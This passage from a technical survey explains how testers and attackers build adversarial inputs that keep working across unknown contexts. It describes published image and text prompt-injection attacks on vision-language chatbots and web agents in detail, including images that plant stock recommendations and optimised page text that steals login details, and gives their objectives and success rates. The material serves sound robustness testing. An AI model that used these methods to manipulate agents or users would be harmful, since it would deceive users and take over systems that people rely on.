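Independent sampling can also overestimate the attack's success rate. If half of real customers had both loans and the other half had neither, independent sampling would produce the same four cases and the same 75%, but the attack would succeed on only 50% of customers. Each feature has the same frequency in both situations, so the tester can't use these frequencies to determine whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

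The simplest way to get features that fit together is to sample whole existing records. If there are none, the tester can generate the features one at a time, making each fit those already chosen. For a mail assistant, the tester could invent a user first, then the emails that person would receive, and then a request those emails might prompt.

Aichberger and colleagues paired each of 12 requests with each of 12 screens. Such pairings are plausible on a desktop, where the position of the icons has little to do with what the user wants. They are less plausible on a social media page, which an agent normally reaches after several steps towards some goal. The researchers therefore also tested an agent that was asked to summarise the site's latest content and had to navigate there itself. On screens outside the search, the memory attack succeeded 45% of the time and the website attack 38%, compared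 with 75% and 84% when requests and screens were simply paired. That one request may explain part of the drop, but the agent's record of its earlier steps also differed from anything in the search.

In a conversation, *u* can depend on *a*. If the attacker's image comes first, it can affect all the model's later replies, which become part of the history. A tester who copies replies from a conversation with a clean image is using a history the attacked model might never have produced. The test should let the model write its own replies with the attack in place, even if the search uses stored replies to save time.

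### Length and position

The length of *u* matters because every extra message puts more text between the attacker's part and the request it has to influence. An attack tuned to one length may rely on that distance. If nobody knows how long real conversations are, a tester can sample several lengths and report success for each, so readers can weight the results by how common they think each length is.

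Position can matter even more. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed an altered image on web pages to make a computer-operating agent issue a harmful command. During the search, the image was always at the same place on a given type of page. It produced the target command in 11 of 12 trials at that place, but in none of 96 trials at eight shifted positions around it.

An attacker who owns the page can choose where the image goes in its layout, so a fixed position may be a fair assumption for part of *P*. But the user's window size, zoom and scrolling also affect where the image appears in the screenshot. Similarly, the attacker's email may come first, last or in the middle of the emails that a mail assistant retrieves. If the attacker cannot control the email's position, *Q* should vary it.

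### Narrow and broad distributions

A narrow *Q* lets the search exploit details that recur in every case, such as the exact position of a patch, and the attack fails when those details change. A broad *Q* removes these shortcuts, but the resulting attack is often weaker on any particular case because the same limited set of changes has to work across many cases.

*Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (Fendley, Lennon and colleagues, 2020) is an early systematic study of this trade-off. The researchers optimised printed-style patches to make the ResNet50 image classifier report a chosen object. They restricted the range of rotations, sizes or positions during optimisation, then tested each patch on 512 images over the full range.

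Fendley and colleagues found that patches optimised over a wider range of rotation angles had a lower peak success rate but a higher average across all angles. They suggest that different regions of the patch compete to work at particular angles, and that optimising over a wide range therefore produces patterns that work moderately well at many.

They compared three rules for placing the patch: where the classifier is most sensitive to the image, where it is least sensitive, and at random. The success rates below are averages for the 15 target objects ranked in the middle for difficulty.

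| Position in the search | Tested at most sensitive position | Tested at random position | Tested at least sensitive position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 88.8% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Random | 89.7% | 84.2% | 76.7% |
| Least sensitive | 72.9% | 65.3% | 88.5% |

Patches optimised for the least sensitive positions did best at those positions, beating the random rule by about 12 percentage points, but did much worse elsewhere. At all other positions, random placement matched or beat both specialised rules. A broad *Q* therefore weakened the attack at only one kind of position, so a tester should not assume that it always does.

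The results for size suggest that the best *Q* for a search need not resemble *P*. Patches optimised at large sizes worked better when shrunk than patches optimised at small sizes did when enlarged. Fendley and colleagues think that a high-resolution patch relies less on individual pixels, so its pattern survives shrinking. All the patches lost much of their effect once they were narrower than about 30% of the image. Changing *Q* could not fix this, so the researchers let the attacker use larger, partly transparent patches. These succeeded more often than smaller opaque patches with the same total opacity.

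Aichberger and colleagues recently compared two kinds of patches on a much larger model, Llama 3.2 Vision. They tuned some patches to a single request and screen, and others to all 144 combinations of 12 requests and 12 screens. The comparison covers the desktop and social media settings and both harmful actions.

| | Tuned to one combination | Tuned to 144 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the cases used in the search | 100% | 90–93% |
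| New requests, same screen | 31–66% | Not measured separately |
| Original request, new screens | 0% | Not measured separately |
| New requests and new screens | Not measured | 75–90% |
| Search steps, desktop | 600 | 20,000 |
| Search steps, social media | 3,000 | 28,000 |

The broad patches did 7 to 10 percentage points worse than the narrow ones on the search cases and took 9 to 33 times as many steps. But they worked on most new combinations, while the narrow patches never worked on a new screen. A patch with hundreds of thousands of adjustable pixels probably has enough of them to work on many screens at once, so an attacker with enough computing time loses little strength. However, the new screens resembled the old ones, showing the same desktop with the icons moved or the same website with different posts.

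For physical objects, an attack can work in only a narrow range of conditions even when *Q* is broad, if *Q* varies the wrong things. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, reconstructed real places in 3D from photographs and viewed the same patch from many angles and distances. Patches that worked from the view used to design them often failed outside a small range of views. Searches that modelled the scene's geometry widened this range, while penalties that only made the pattern smoother or easier to print were largely unrelated to it.

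A tester can use this trade-off by running separate searches with a narrow *Q* and a broad *Q*. The narrow one represents an attacker who knows the target's habits, and the broad one represents an attacker who has to attack people they don't know. The tester should then try the attacks from both searches on the same test cases, because a success rate measured only on the narrow *Q* doesn't show how well an attack works on strangers.

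### An image that must act after an unknown conversation

Schlarmann and Hein's attack, Visual Memory Injection, combines most of these choices. An attacker makes small changes to an attractive photograph and posts it online. A user downloads it, asks a chatbot about it, then discusses other things. Many messages later, the user asks which stock to buy, and the chatbot recommends the one the attacker chose. This is possible because the image stays in the model's context, so the model processes it again for every reply. Here *a* is the altered image and *u* is the conversation.

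The attacker has full access to the model's parameters and may change each colour value in the image by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a limit usually written as 8/255. Within that limit, the search maximises the sum

log *p*(normal reply | first question, *a*) + log *p*(target reply | history, trigger question, *a*).

The first term, which Schlarmann and Hein call benign anchoring, rewards the model for answering the user's opening question normally. Without it, the model may recommend the stock immediately and make the user suspicious. The second term makes the model give the attacker's reply when the user asks about the chosen topic.

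The search cycles through seven histories in the second term. The shortest contains only the opening question and its normal reply, and each of the others adds one exchange to the previous history on an unrelated subject, such as budgeting apps or slow Wi-Fi. The search switches to the next history every five steps and returns to the shortest after the longest, completing about 57 cycles in 2,000 steps. With the trigger question included, the longest conversation has 8 turns.

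The seven histories in this *Q* vary widely in length but very little in content. They are all the start of the same conversation, cut off at different points, with stored replies that the model gave under normal conditions. If the attack works in other conversations, it does so without having been optimized on any other questions.

Schlarmann and Hein tested the attack on three open models: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. The targets were recommendations of a phone, a car that does not exist, a political party and a stock. For the phone and car they used 20 ordinary photographs, and for the party and stock 20 pictures of landmarks. Between the opening question and the trigger, the test inserted up to 25 other questions, for a maximum of 27 turns. The questions came from three sets:

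- a varied set whose first six questions were the ones used in the search
- a second varied set that was entirely held out
- a held-out set in which every question concerned planning a holiday

The model wrote new replies throughout the test with the altered image present, so the image could influence the conversation history as well as the final answer. In one conversation that Schlarmann and Hein reproduce, the image showed a landmark in Seville, and Seville was the first holiday destination Qwen2.5-VL suggested.

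An attack counted as a success only if the final reply contained the target recommendation and no earlier reply mentioned it. A keyword search tested both conditions. Four people then checked 28 final replies and 28 earlier ones, and agreed with the keyword search every time about whether the target behaviour was present. They also judged 95.2% of the earlier replies helpful. All of these replies came from conversations already counted as successes, so the check shows that false successes were rare, but it could not find successes that the keyword search missed.

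The attack sometimes succeeded for every model and every target. It could still work after all 25 intervening questions, when more than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) separated the image from the trigger. The rate at which the target leaked into earlier replies hardly changed with conversation length, so leaks mostly happened near the start.

The attack also worked on both held-out sets. LLaVA-OneVision was the easiest of the three models to attack with the holiday questions, and in most cases with the varied questions too. Qwen3-VL was generally harder to attack than the older Qwen2.5-VL.

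Users will rarely repeat the attacker's wording, so Schlarmann and Hein also wrote three paraphrases of each opening and trigger question. The attack succeeded slightly less often with these. Images made for Qwen3-VL succeeded at similar rates on two models that other developers had fine-tuned from it, one for Southeast Asian languages and one for medicine.

The researchers tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time, using Qwen3-VL and the stock target. An attack aimed only at the trigger question, with no history and no anchor, almost always failed after the first turn. Adding the anchor helped in very short conversations. Adding a conversation history fixed at its longest length helped at all lengths, but cycling through different lengths of the same conversation worked best, especially after several turns.

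Increasing the search from 500 steps to 2,000 improved success at almost all lengths, but increasing it to 8,000 brought no consistent further gain and reduced success on the holiday questions. Schlarmann and Hein interpret this as overfitting, meaning the image had become too closely adapted to the conversation used in the search.

The test covers many lengths but only three sequences of questions. Every conversation opens with the anchor question or a paraphrase of it and contains one image, shown at 224 by 224 pixels. Neither the search nor the test included users who open with a different request or websites that compress the picture. The results are good evidence that an image can keep its effect through a long conversation on other subjects, but they do not measure how often that would happen among real users.

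### Signs of a badly chosen distribution

Someone who knows the system can find some problems by reading a few dozen draws from *Q* and looking for combinations that could not occur, like the customer with two loans. If even a small number of real cases is available, the tester can train a classifier to tell them apart from draws from *Q*. If the classifier does this easily on cases it has not seen, *Q* differs from *P*, though perhaps in a way that does not affect the attack, such as punctuation.

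Other signs appear only when the attack runs. If success collapses after a small change to something the search held fixed, as when Liu and colleagues moved their image, this suggests that *Q* was too narrow in that respect. If longer searching raises success on draws from *Q* but lowers it on cases from another source, the attack is probably overfitting to *Q*. The second source is essential because new draws from *Q* share *Q*'s peculiarities and may show no decline.

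A large drop in success between stored inputs and the live system is harder to interpret. Across 600 cases, the images that Liu and colleagues made got the model to produce the target command 84.5% of the time. The agent's software recognised the output as the intended action in 47.0% of cases, and the harmful change to the computer happened in 20.3%. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the drop to page rendering, cropping, compression and small shifts in layout, which disturbed patterns learned from stored screenshots. A better *Q* would include these effects. But some agents failed because they wrote the command in the wrong format or clicked in the wrong place, and changing the screenshots in *Q* might not fix those failures.

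A distribution *Q* can closely match the real average success rate and still be badly wrong under particular conditions. Yuan and Zhang checked two patch simulation methods against photographs of real patches in seven places. Their three-dimensional reconstructions agreed 99.30% with the photographs' overall success rate, and the usual method of pasting a stretched or rotated patch onto a flat image agreed 93.54%. But in close views from a steep angle, the flat method could predict a high success rate where the real patch almost never worked.

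## Replacing the expectation with samples

The expected loss under *Q* is an average over every surrounding input that *Q* can produce. The attacker or tester can calculate this average exactly if *Q* contains only 144 combinations of requests and screens. But if *Q* generates whole conversations, *u* has too many possible values to do this, so they estimate the average from a sample.

One approach is to draw *N* surrounding inputs once, *u*₁ to *u*_N, and then minimise

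(1/*N*) × [ loss(*a*, *u*₁) + … + loss(*a*, *u*_N) ].

Because the sample is fixed, the attacker can compute this average exactly after every step and see whether it has fallen. Alternatively, the attacker can draw a fresh batch of *B* inputs at every step and change *a* to lower the average loss on that batch. The loss may then rise after a step that improved *a*, just because the next batch is harder, so the attacker can only judge progress over many steps.

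Many searches divide a fixed pool of samples into batches and go through the pool repeatedly. An attacker who has only a log or a public dataset has to do this or use the whole pool at each step. Drawing new samples for every batch requires a source that can keep generating them, such as a language model that writes conversations or a program that simulates camera views.

Using a small batch of surrounding inputs at each step takes far fewer model calls than using a large fixed set. Suppose a search takes 1,000 steps, and computing the loss and gradient for one surrounding input takes one model call. Using all of a fixed set of 2,000 inputs at every step takes 2,000,000 calls, while using batches of 25 takes 25,000. If each batch is newly sampled rather than taken from the fixed set, the batched search also uses 25,000 inputs instead of 2,000.

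### Why a small batch can be enough

Let *g(u)* be the gradient of loss(*a*, *u*) with respect to *a*. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the gradient of the expected loss is E[ *g(u)* ]. The batch gives the estimate

(1/*B*) × [ *g*(*u*₁) + … + *g*(*u*_B) ].

Each *u* in the batch comes from *Q*, so each term has expectation E[ *g(u)* ], and so does their average. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is too high in some batches and too low in others but correct on average.

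Suppose one entry of *g(u)* has standard deviation σ across surrounding inputs. If the draws are independent, the sum of *B* such entries has variance *B*σ². Dividing the sum by *B* divides the variance by *B*², which leaves σ²/*B*. The standard deviation of the estimate is therefore σ/√*B*, so halving the typical error takes four times as many inputs.

For example, suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 0.2, and the gradients for individual surrounding inputs are normally distributed around it with standard deviation 1.

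| Batch size | Standard deviation of the estimate | Chance that the estimate has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 42% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 2,000 | 0.022 | Almost zero |

A batch of 25 gives a much noisier gradient than a batch of 2,000, but the attacker can take 80 steps with the smaller batch using about the same compute as one step with the larger. If the steps are small, their independent errors largely cancel.

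An attack that averages over surrounding inputs still needs a surrogate loss. If success is measured as yes or no, the gradient estimated from a batch of any size is almost always zero, even where the true success rate rises with *a*.

### Expectation over transformation

Athalye and colleagues introduced this kind of sampling to adversarial examples in 2017. Some earlier physical attacks, including patterned glasses frames that fooled a face-recognition system, had optimised one pattern over a fixed set of photographs. Expectation over transformation instead draws new viewing conditions during the search. Its objective is to maximise

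E[ log *P*(target label | *t*(*x′*)) ] − λ × E[ distance( *t*(*x′*), *t*(*x*) ) ].

Here *x* is the original image or surface pattern, *x′* is the altered version (the controlled part *a*), and *t* is a random transformation such as a rotation or a change of lighting (the surrounding input *u*). The second term, weighted by λ, penalises visible changes. This term compares the two versions after the transformation because that is how a viewer would see them, and it measures colours on a scale where distance roughly matches perceived difference.

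At each step, the algorithm draws a batch of transformations, applies them to *x′*, and computes the classifier's log-probability for the target label. It then backpropagates through the classifier and the transformations to *x′*, uses the gradient to update *x′*, and clips any values that are no longer valid colours.

For a solid object, the transformation includes rendering it from a particular angle. Once the angle, distance and lighting are fixed, each pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of pixels on the object's surface plus a constant. The whole picture is therefore *Mx′* + *b*, where *M* is a matrix of weights and *b* contains the constants, and this has a simple gradient. Computing a new *M* and *b* for every pose is slow, so Athalye and colleagues reused up to 32 of the 40 poses from one batch to the next. As a result, consecutive batches share many of their errors, which cancel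 more slowly.

The first test used 1,000 photographs, each altered to make the classifier give a randomly chosen target label. Each altered photograph was tested under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness and noise, and on average the classifier gave the target label in 96.4% of cases. The second test used 200 simulated 3D objects, made by combining 10 shapes with 20 target labels each. Over 100 random poses per object, the average success rate was 83.4%. Success rates varied much more between objects than between photographs, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points compared with 4.4, so the rates for some objects were far below the average.

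For the printed turtle and baseball, the researchers added camera noise, a wider range of lighting and errors in the printer's colours to the distribution. When the classifier did not give the target label, it was usually still wrong. It recognised the turtle in only 2 of 100 photographs and the baseball in 10 of 100. The researchers took these photographs while walking around the objects, so the test used real viewing conditions rather than draws from *Q*. The test proves that such attacks are possible, but two objects are too few to estimate how often they work.

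Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of transformations generally required larger changes to the image. Drawing more samples cannot remove this requirement. For example, if the transformation replaced every pixel with a random value, no image could keep its adversarial effect.

### Small batches and sign steps

Attacks on images often use only the sign of each gradient entry and change every pixel by the same amount. The sign of an unbiased gradient estimate can be biased. Suppose a pixel's gradient is +10 for one surrounding input in ten and −1 for the other nine. The average is +0.1, but an attacker who samples one input at a time moves the pixel the wrong way 90% of the time. Averaging the gradient over ten sampled inputs gives the correct sign 65% of the time.

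*Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* describes a related problem. If a pixel's gradient is −0.01 in one batch and 1.00 in the next, the total is 0.99, but the two sign steps cancel. Larger batches make the gradient more stable and reduce the number of sign steps, but very large batches led to weaker attacks in the paper's experiments. The researchers argue that noise from small batches helps the search escape solutions that work only on the images used to find them.

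Stochastic gradient aggregation is meant to keep the useful noise without the cancellation. It goes through a large batch of 250 images in small batches, typically of 10. After each small batch, it records the gradient and takes a provisional sign step. At the end, it discards the provisional steps, adds up the recorded gradients and takes a single sign step from the original pattern.

With 500 images in the search, the resulting patterns changed the labels of 78.60% of new images on average across five networks, compared with 62.98% for ordinary sign steps. The new method computes more gradients, which might have explained the improvement, so the researchers also tried keeping the provisional steps and ignoring the recorded total, which takes as many gradient calculations. It did considerably worse, which suggests that the aggregation itself helps.

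### Objectives that a batch estimates wrongly

A batch gives an unbiased estimate of an average, but not necessarily of a quantity computed from that average. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability 0.9 for half of all surrounding inputs and 0.1 for the other half. Its mean success probability is 0.5, which has a log loss of 0.693. But the log losses of 0.9 and 0.1 are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204.

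If the attacker wants to minimise the log loss of the mean but samples one input at a time, the estimates average 1.204 instead of 0.693. Taking more steps doesn't correct this, because every step estimates the wrong objective. A larger batch helps if the attacker averages the success probabilities before taking the logarithm. With two inputs per batch, the estimates average 0.949, and they approach 0.693 as the batch grows.

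The mistake can change which attack comes out best. In the earlier comparison, attack X had the higher mean success and therefore the lower log loss of the mean, but attack Y had the lower mean log loss, so an attacker who wanted X could end up with Y. The simplest remedy is to maximise the mean success probability directly. This objective has the same optimum as the log loss of the mean, and a batch gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient.

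Worst-case objectives are harder to sample. The highest loss in a batch is usually below the highest loss in *Q*, and never above it. With a batch of one, minimising the worst loss is the same as minimising the mean, because there is only one input. With a batch of 25, the worst input is on average at about the 96th percentile of loss. The batch size therefore changes what the attacker is optimising. If an attack fails on only 1% of surrounding inputs, 78% of batches of 25 contain none of those inputs.

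Quantiles are also hard to estimate from small batches. A batch of 25 contains on average 1.25 inputs from the worst 5%, and 28% of such batches contain none, so a batch this size gives a poor estimate of the 5% quantile. A batch of 400 contains about 20. An attacker can also compute the quantile or maximum over a large fixed sample, but this takes a model call for every input in the sample at each step.

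*GhostPrompt*'s objective avoids this difficulty because it takes a separate maximum for each picture and then averages, so sampling the pictures introduces no bias.

### Averaging over images and transformations

Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, studied an objective that includes a threshold. They wanted a pattern that would mislead a classifier on many images even after the pattern had been rotated, shifted or changed in brightness, as might happen to a sticker on a camera lens. Here *u* has two parts, the image and the transformation of the pattern. They counted the pattern as successful under a transformation if the transformed pattern changed the labels of more than 60% of the images, and looked for a pattern that succeeded under as many transformations as possible.

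To decide how many transformations to draw, they used a standard bound on the error of an estimated proportion. The estimate is within ψ of the true proportion with probability at least 1 − φ if the number of independent draws is at least

ln(2/φ) / (2ψ²).

With ψ and φ both set to 0.05, this gives 738 draws, regardless of how many kinds of transformation there are. The algorithm pairs all 738 with every image in a batch and averages the loss over the pairs, so a batch of 32 images requires 23,616 evaluations for one gradient. The algorithm keeps adjusting the pattern on the same batch until the estimated proportion reaches a target or 40 rounds have passed, then moves on to the next batch.

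The results below are for ImageNet photographs and the hardest mixture of transformations, which combined rotation, shifting, shearing, scaling and changes in brightness and contrast.

| Search method | Labels changed, pattern untransformed | Labels changed, pattern transformed | Transformations above the 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard universal perturbation | 95.5% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
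| Plain gradient steps over images and transformations | 85.6% | 64.8% | 63.1% |
| Xu and Singh's method | 91.3% | 75.3% | 86.4% |

The standard pattern was the strongest when unaltered, but it lost most of its effect after a transformation. Sampling transformations during the search prevented most of this loss, even with plain gradient steps. Xu and Singh's method took 118 minutes, compared with 32 for plain steps. Limited to 32 minutes, it still reached the threshold for 72.0% of transformations. Plain steps levelled off at around 65% even when given 118 minutes, so the longer running time doesn't explain the whole difference.

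The bound of 738 draws applies to a pattern chosen before the transformations are drawn. The algorithm checks many patterns and stops when one passes, so the chosen pattern is more likely to have passed partly by luck. The guarantee holds for the final pattern only if it is tested on a new set of transformations. Xu and Singh also point out that some of their transformations don't satisfy their theorem's assumptions about the distribution of transformed patterns.

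### Overfitting to the sample

Suppose an attacker tries 100 useless candidates, each of which succeeds on half of all surrounding inputs by chance. The attacker tests every candidate on the same 5 inputs. A given candidate succeeds on all 5 with probability 1/32, or about 3%. If the candidates' results are independent, the probability that at least one of the 100 does so is

1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 96%.

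The attacker will almost certainly find a candidate with a perfect score, but that candidate will succeed on only half of new inputs. Each candidate's score was an unbiased estimate before the attacker looked at the results, but the winner's score is biased upwards because the attacker chose it for being high.

With 10 inputs instead of 5, the probability of a perfect score among the 100 candidates falls to 9%. With 20 inputs, it is about one in ten thousand. The number of inputs needed grows more slowly than the number of candidates. In this example, trying 100,000 candidates with 20 inputs again gives a probability of 9%, so a thousand times as many candidates requires only about 10 more inputs. Real candidates are often small variations on each other, so their results aren't independent and the exact numbers will differ.

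Fresh batches reduce this kind of overfitting because the search can't keep adapting to the same inputs. Before the attacker uses a new batch to change *a*, the loss on that batch is also an unbiased estimate of the current attack's expected loss under *Q*. But if the attacker tries many candidates on the batch and keeps the best, that candidate's score on the batch is biased. So the tester still needs held-out inputs for the final measurement, with a confidence interval to show how much the result could vary by chance.

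### How many inputs a search needs

The best evidence on sample size comes from universal perturbations. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared searches using 500 images with searches using 10,000. They tested every pattern on 50,000 other images. The table gives the share of these images whose labels changed on two of the networks, AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet152.

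| Search method | AlexNet, 500 images | AlexNet, 10,000 images | ResNet152, 500 images | ResNet152, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign steps | 89.20% | 96.30% | 18.87% | 90.33% |
| Stochastic gradient aggregation | 94.91% | 96.99% | 43.01% | 92.86% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 96.13% | 97.19% | 83.92% | 92.90% |

The three methods differ by less than 3 percentage points on either network with 10,000 images, but by 65 points on ResNet152 with 500 images. A tester who has few surrounding inputs and uses only the simplest method could therefore conclude that a vulnerable model is nearly safe.

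Zhang and colleagues' method makes the search harder in a similar way to *GhostPrompt*. For each batch, it first adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that the model classifies the unaltered images more confidently. It then adjusts the images to increase that confidence further, and then updates the pattern to cause errors. It discards the adjusted model and images after each batch, and allows larger adjustments as the search goes on. The same 500 images provide many different tests for the pattern, which may be why the method needs fewer images. But the method is slower. On a network called VGG16, it took 2 hours 21 minutes, compared with 28 minutes for ordinary sign steps.

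Overfitting may not be the only reason small samples did badly. According to the paper's settings, each search went through its images 20 times in batches of 125. If this was also true of the smaller sets, a search with 500 images took only 80 steps, while one with 10,000 took 1,600. Some of the weak patterns may have needed more steps. A tester can distinguish the two explanations by measuring success on both the search images and new images. If success is high only on the search images, the search has overfitted. If it is low on both, the search probably needs more steps or a better method.

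Success levels off once the sample is large enough, as Zhang and colleagues and the gradient aggregation paper both found. Xu and Singh's method, which also had to cope with transformations, gave good results with 500 images, improved up to about 4,000, and gained little after that. These numbers depend on the model, the method and the variety in *Q*, so they are not a rule for emails or conversations. A tester can find the equivalent number by repeatedly doubling *N* and measuring success on the same held-out inputs until it stops rising.

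### Searching over text

Plain gradient descent doesn't work on text, because a language model's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. The model converts each token to a list of numbers, and the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to those numbers. But a small gradient step usually produces a list that matches no token, and rounding to the nearest token often gives back the original one.

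The attacker can still use the gradient to choose which replacements to try. For each position in the text, the gradient roughly predicts how much each possible new token would change the loss. Greedy coordinate gradient, a common method, shortlists the replacements with the best predictions, runs a random selection of them through the model, and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. It then repeats the process from the new text. Testing the replacements in the model matters because swapping a token is a large change, and the gradient only predicts the effect of small ones.

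Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, used this method against an agent that operates a web browser. The agent ran on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. At each step, it read the user's goal, a list of available actions and a text version of the current page. The attacker controlled one piece of text within the page, so *u* consisted of everything before and after it. For *n* such contexts, the search minimised

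− Σ log *p*(target action | before_i, *a*, after_i), summed over *i* = 1 to *n*.

Minimizing the sum over *n* contexts is the fixed-sample approach, because the same attack minimizes both the sum and the average. The main difference from an image attack is the amount of computation. Comparing 128 candidate replacements in 25 contexts takes 3,200 evaluations per step, in addition to the gradients. An attacker could use a smaller batch of contexts at each step, but should test all the candidates on the same batch. Otherwise a candidate could win only because its contexts were easier.

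In one experiment, Johnson and colleagues fixed the website and varied the user's goal. They used 25 goals in each search and tested the result on 200 instructions. On the hardest of five websites, the agent took the attacker's chosen action 83% of the time. In another experiment, they fixed the attacker's aim, to obtain a user's login details, and varied the website. The search used copies of 8 login pages, and the attack obtained details on 7 of these pages. It obtained at least one of the username and password on 6 of 11 new pages, but both on only 3.

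This drop suggests overfitting, but 11 pages is a small test. The two experiments also differed in more than the number of contexts. Changing the user's goal alters one or two sentences of what the agent reads, while changing the website alters most of it. Johnson and colleagues did not vary *n* within either experiment, so their results don't show how many pages the second attack would have needed.

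Many of the failed attacks involved surrounding instructions with only one obvious action, such as clicking a named logo. In others, the model began by explaining its reasoning and did not produce the target action. The researchers suggest that in both groups the model already gave a high probability to some other reply, which the attack had to overcome. A sample with few such instructions would make the attack look stronger than it is.

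### When the attacker sees only the output

An attacker with black-box access can estimate gradients by finite differences. For one entry of *a*, the estimate is

[ loss(*a* + *h*, *u*) − loss(*a* − *h*, *u*) ] / 2*h*,

where *h* is a small change to that entry. This takes two model calls. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, so estimating its whole gradient this way takes 301,056 calls for each surrounding input. The attacker can reduce the cost by changing all the entries at once in a random direction, measuring the slope in that direction, and averaging the results over many directions. With 50 directions and 25 surrounding inputs, each step takes 2,500 calls, although the gradient is much noisier.

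Both calls in a pair should use the same *u*. Suppose the change in *a* alters the loss by 0.01, while the loss varies between surrounding inputs with a standard deviation of 1. If the two calls use different surrounding inputs, the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of about 1.41, 141 times the effect the attacker wants to measure. Using the same input in both calls removes most of this variation. An attacker can do this on their own copy of a system, but usually not on the real target, where they don't control what surrounds their text. If the model chooses its words at random, some noise remains even with the same *u*.

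For text, the attacker can skip gradients by proposing new wordings, scoring each on the same sample of surrounding inputs and keeping the best. This works well if the model reveals the probability of its output, because a wording can then score better before it succeeds. If the attacker sees only success or failure, the scores are much less precise. For a wording that succeeds half the time, the measured success rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points with 25 inputs and 2.5 points with 400. Distinguishing two wordings with similar success rates therefore takes many calls to the model.

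The attacker can save calls by eliminating weak candidates early. For example, they might test 64 wordings on 5 inputs each, then keep the best 32 and test those on 10 new inputs each. They would continue halving the candidates and doubling the inputs until they compare the last two on 160 inputs. This takes 1,920 calls, compared with 10,240 to test all 64 wordings on 160 inputs. However, a good wording may be eliminated because it does badly on the first few inputs.

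Even an attacker who sees only the model's final label may not need a large sample. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) searched for universal perturbations using between 32 and 256 images. Larger sets gave better results, but a pattern found with only 32 images changed VGG16's labels for more than half of 10,000 other images. The same pattern also fooled a different network, ResNet50, on more than 30% of the images.

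## When the unknown part is a user history or another firm's data

A seller who edits a listing needs it to do well on average over shoppers' histories. The objective is to maximise the exposure rate,

E[ 1 if the item is in the top *K* for *u*, otherwise 0 ],

where *K* is the number of items on the shopper's list.

Shops often rely on suppliers for product photographs because maintaining their own for a whole catalogue is impractical, according to *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020). A supplier can therefore change a photograph slightly so that the recommender model predicts a higher relevance for the product.

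Researchers limit the edits in different ways. *AUV-Fusion* (2025) uses an objective that subtracts a penalty for visible distortion from the exposure rate. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) instead sets strict limits on text edits. For example, an edit may change at most 10% of the words and must keep the meaning close to the original.

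### Why rank needs a surrogate

Like other success rates, the exposure rate has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so attacks commonly maximize the item's predicted score, averaged over users, instead. *VENOMREC* (2026) describes Liu and Larson's INSA attack, which changes a photograph's pixels to raise the predicted score across all users. Another of their attacks, EXPA, has an objective that doesn't involve users. It makes the photograph resemble a popular item's photograph in the model's internal representation.

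The edit that raises an item's average score the most can fail to put it on the most lists. Suppose an item scores 2 with every shopper. It needs a score above 3 to appear on the list of one half of the shoppers, and a score above 9 for the other half. One edit adds 1.5 to every score, which puts the item on half of the lists. Another adds 5 for the shoppers with the higher cut-off and nothing for the rest. The second edit raises the average score by more (2.5 compared with 1.5), but puts the item on nobody's list.

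An attacker who can see competing items' scores can avoid this by replacing the yes-or-no outcome with a smooth function of the gap between the item's score and the cut-off. With the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), the first edit averages 0.31 and the second 0.19, so the surrogate ranks them correctly.

### Which shoppers to sample

Most studies draw shoppers uniformly from a dataset. But a site produces a new list at each visit, so frequent visitors matter more to a seller than a uniform draw suggests. If 10% of shoppers make half of the visits, a uniform sample gives them 10% of the weight instead of 50%.

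The sample also has to be large when exposure is rare. If an item appears on 0.28% of lists, it will appear for about three shoppers on average in a sample of 1,000, and the measured rate will have a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points. Averaging over many items helps, as does testing the original and edited listings on the same shoppers.

### Changing a few words in a title

In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited product titles after the models had been trained. They chose edits to raise the predicted preference for the item, averaged over users. One of their four target models, RecFormer, is a sequential recommender, which predicts what a shopper will want next from the series of items they chose before. It reads these items as a list of titles.

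The researchers chose 10% of the items at random from each of three Amazon datasets and measured how often each item reached a shopper's top 50. They tried adding words such as "excellent", asking GPT-3.5 for a more attractive title, and running several search methods that query the model to see which changes raise the score, including TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones, and DeepWordBug, which introduces typing errors.

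| Titles | Exposure, Sports | Exposure, Beauty | Exposure, Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.28% | 0.46% | 0.44% |
| Positive words added | 0.24% | 0.39% | 0.44% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 0.29% | 0.58% | 0.55% |
| DeepWordBug | 1.49% | 2.13% | 1.60% |
| TextFooler | 1.55% | 2.84% | 2.23% |

Praise did not increase exposure on RecFormer, and attractive rewriting increased it only a little. TextFooler increased exposure about fivefold or sixfold, but the average item still reached fewer than 3% of shoppers. It changed three or four words per title and used roughly 85 to 105 queries per item. A tester should report both the ratio and the absolute rate, because exposure may still be low after a sixfold increase.

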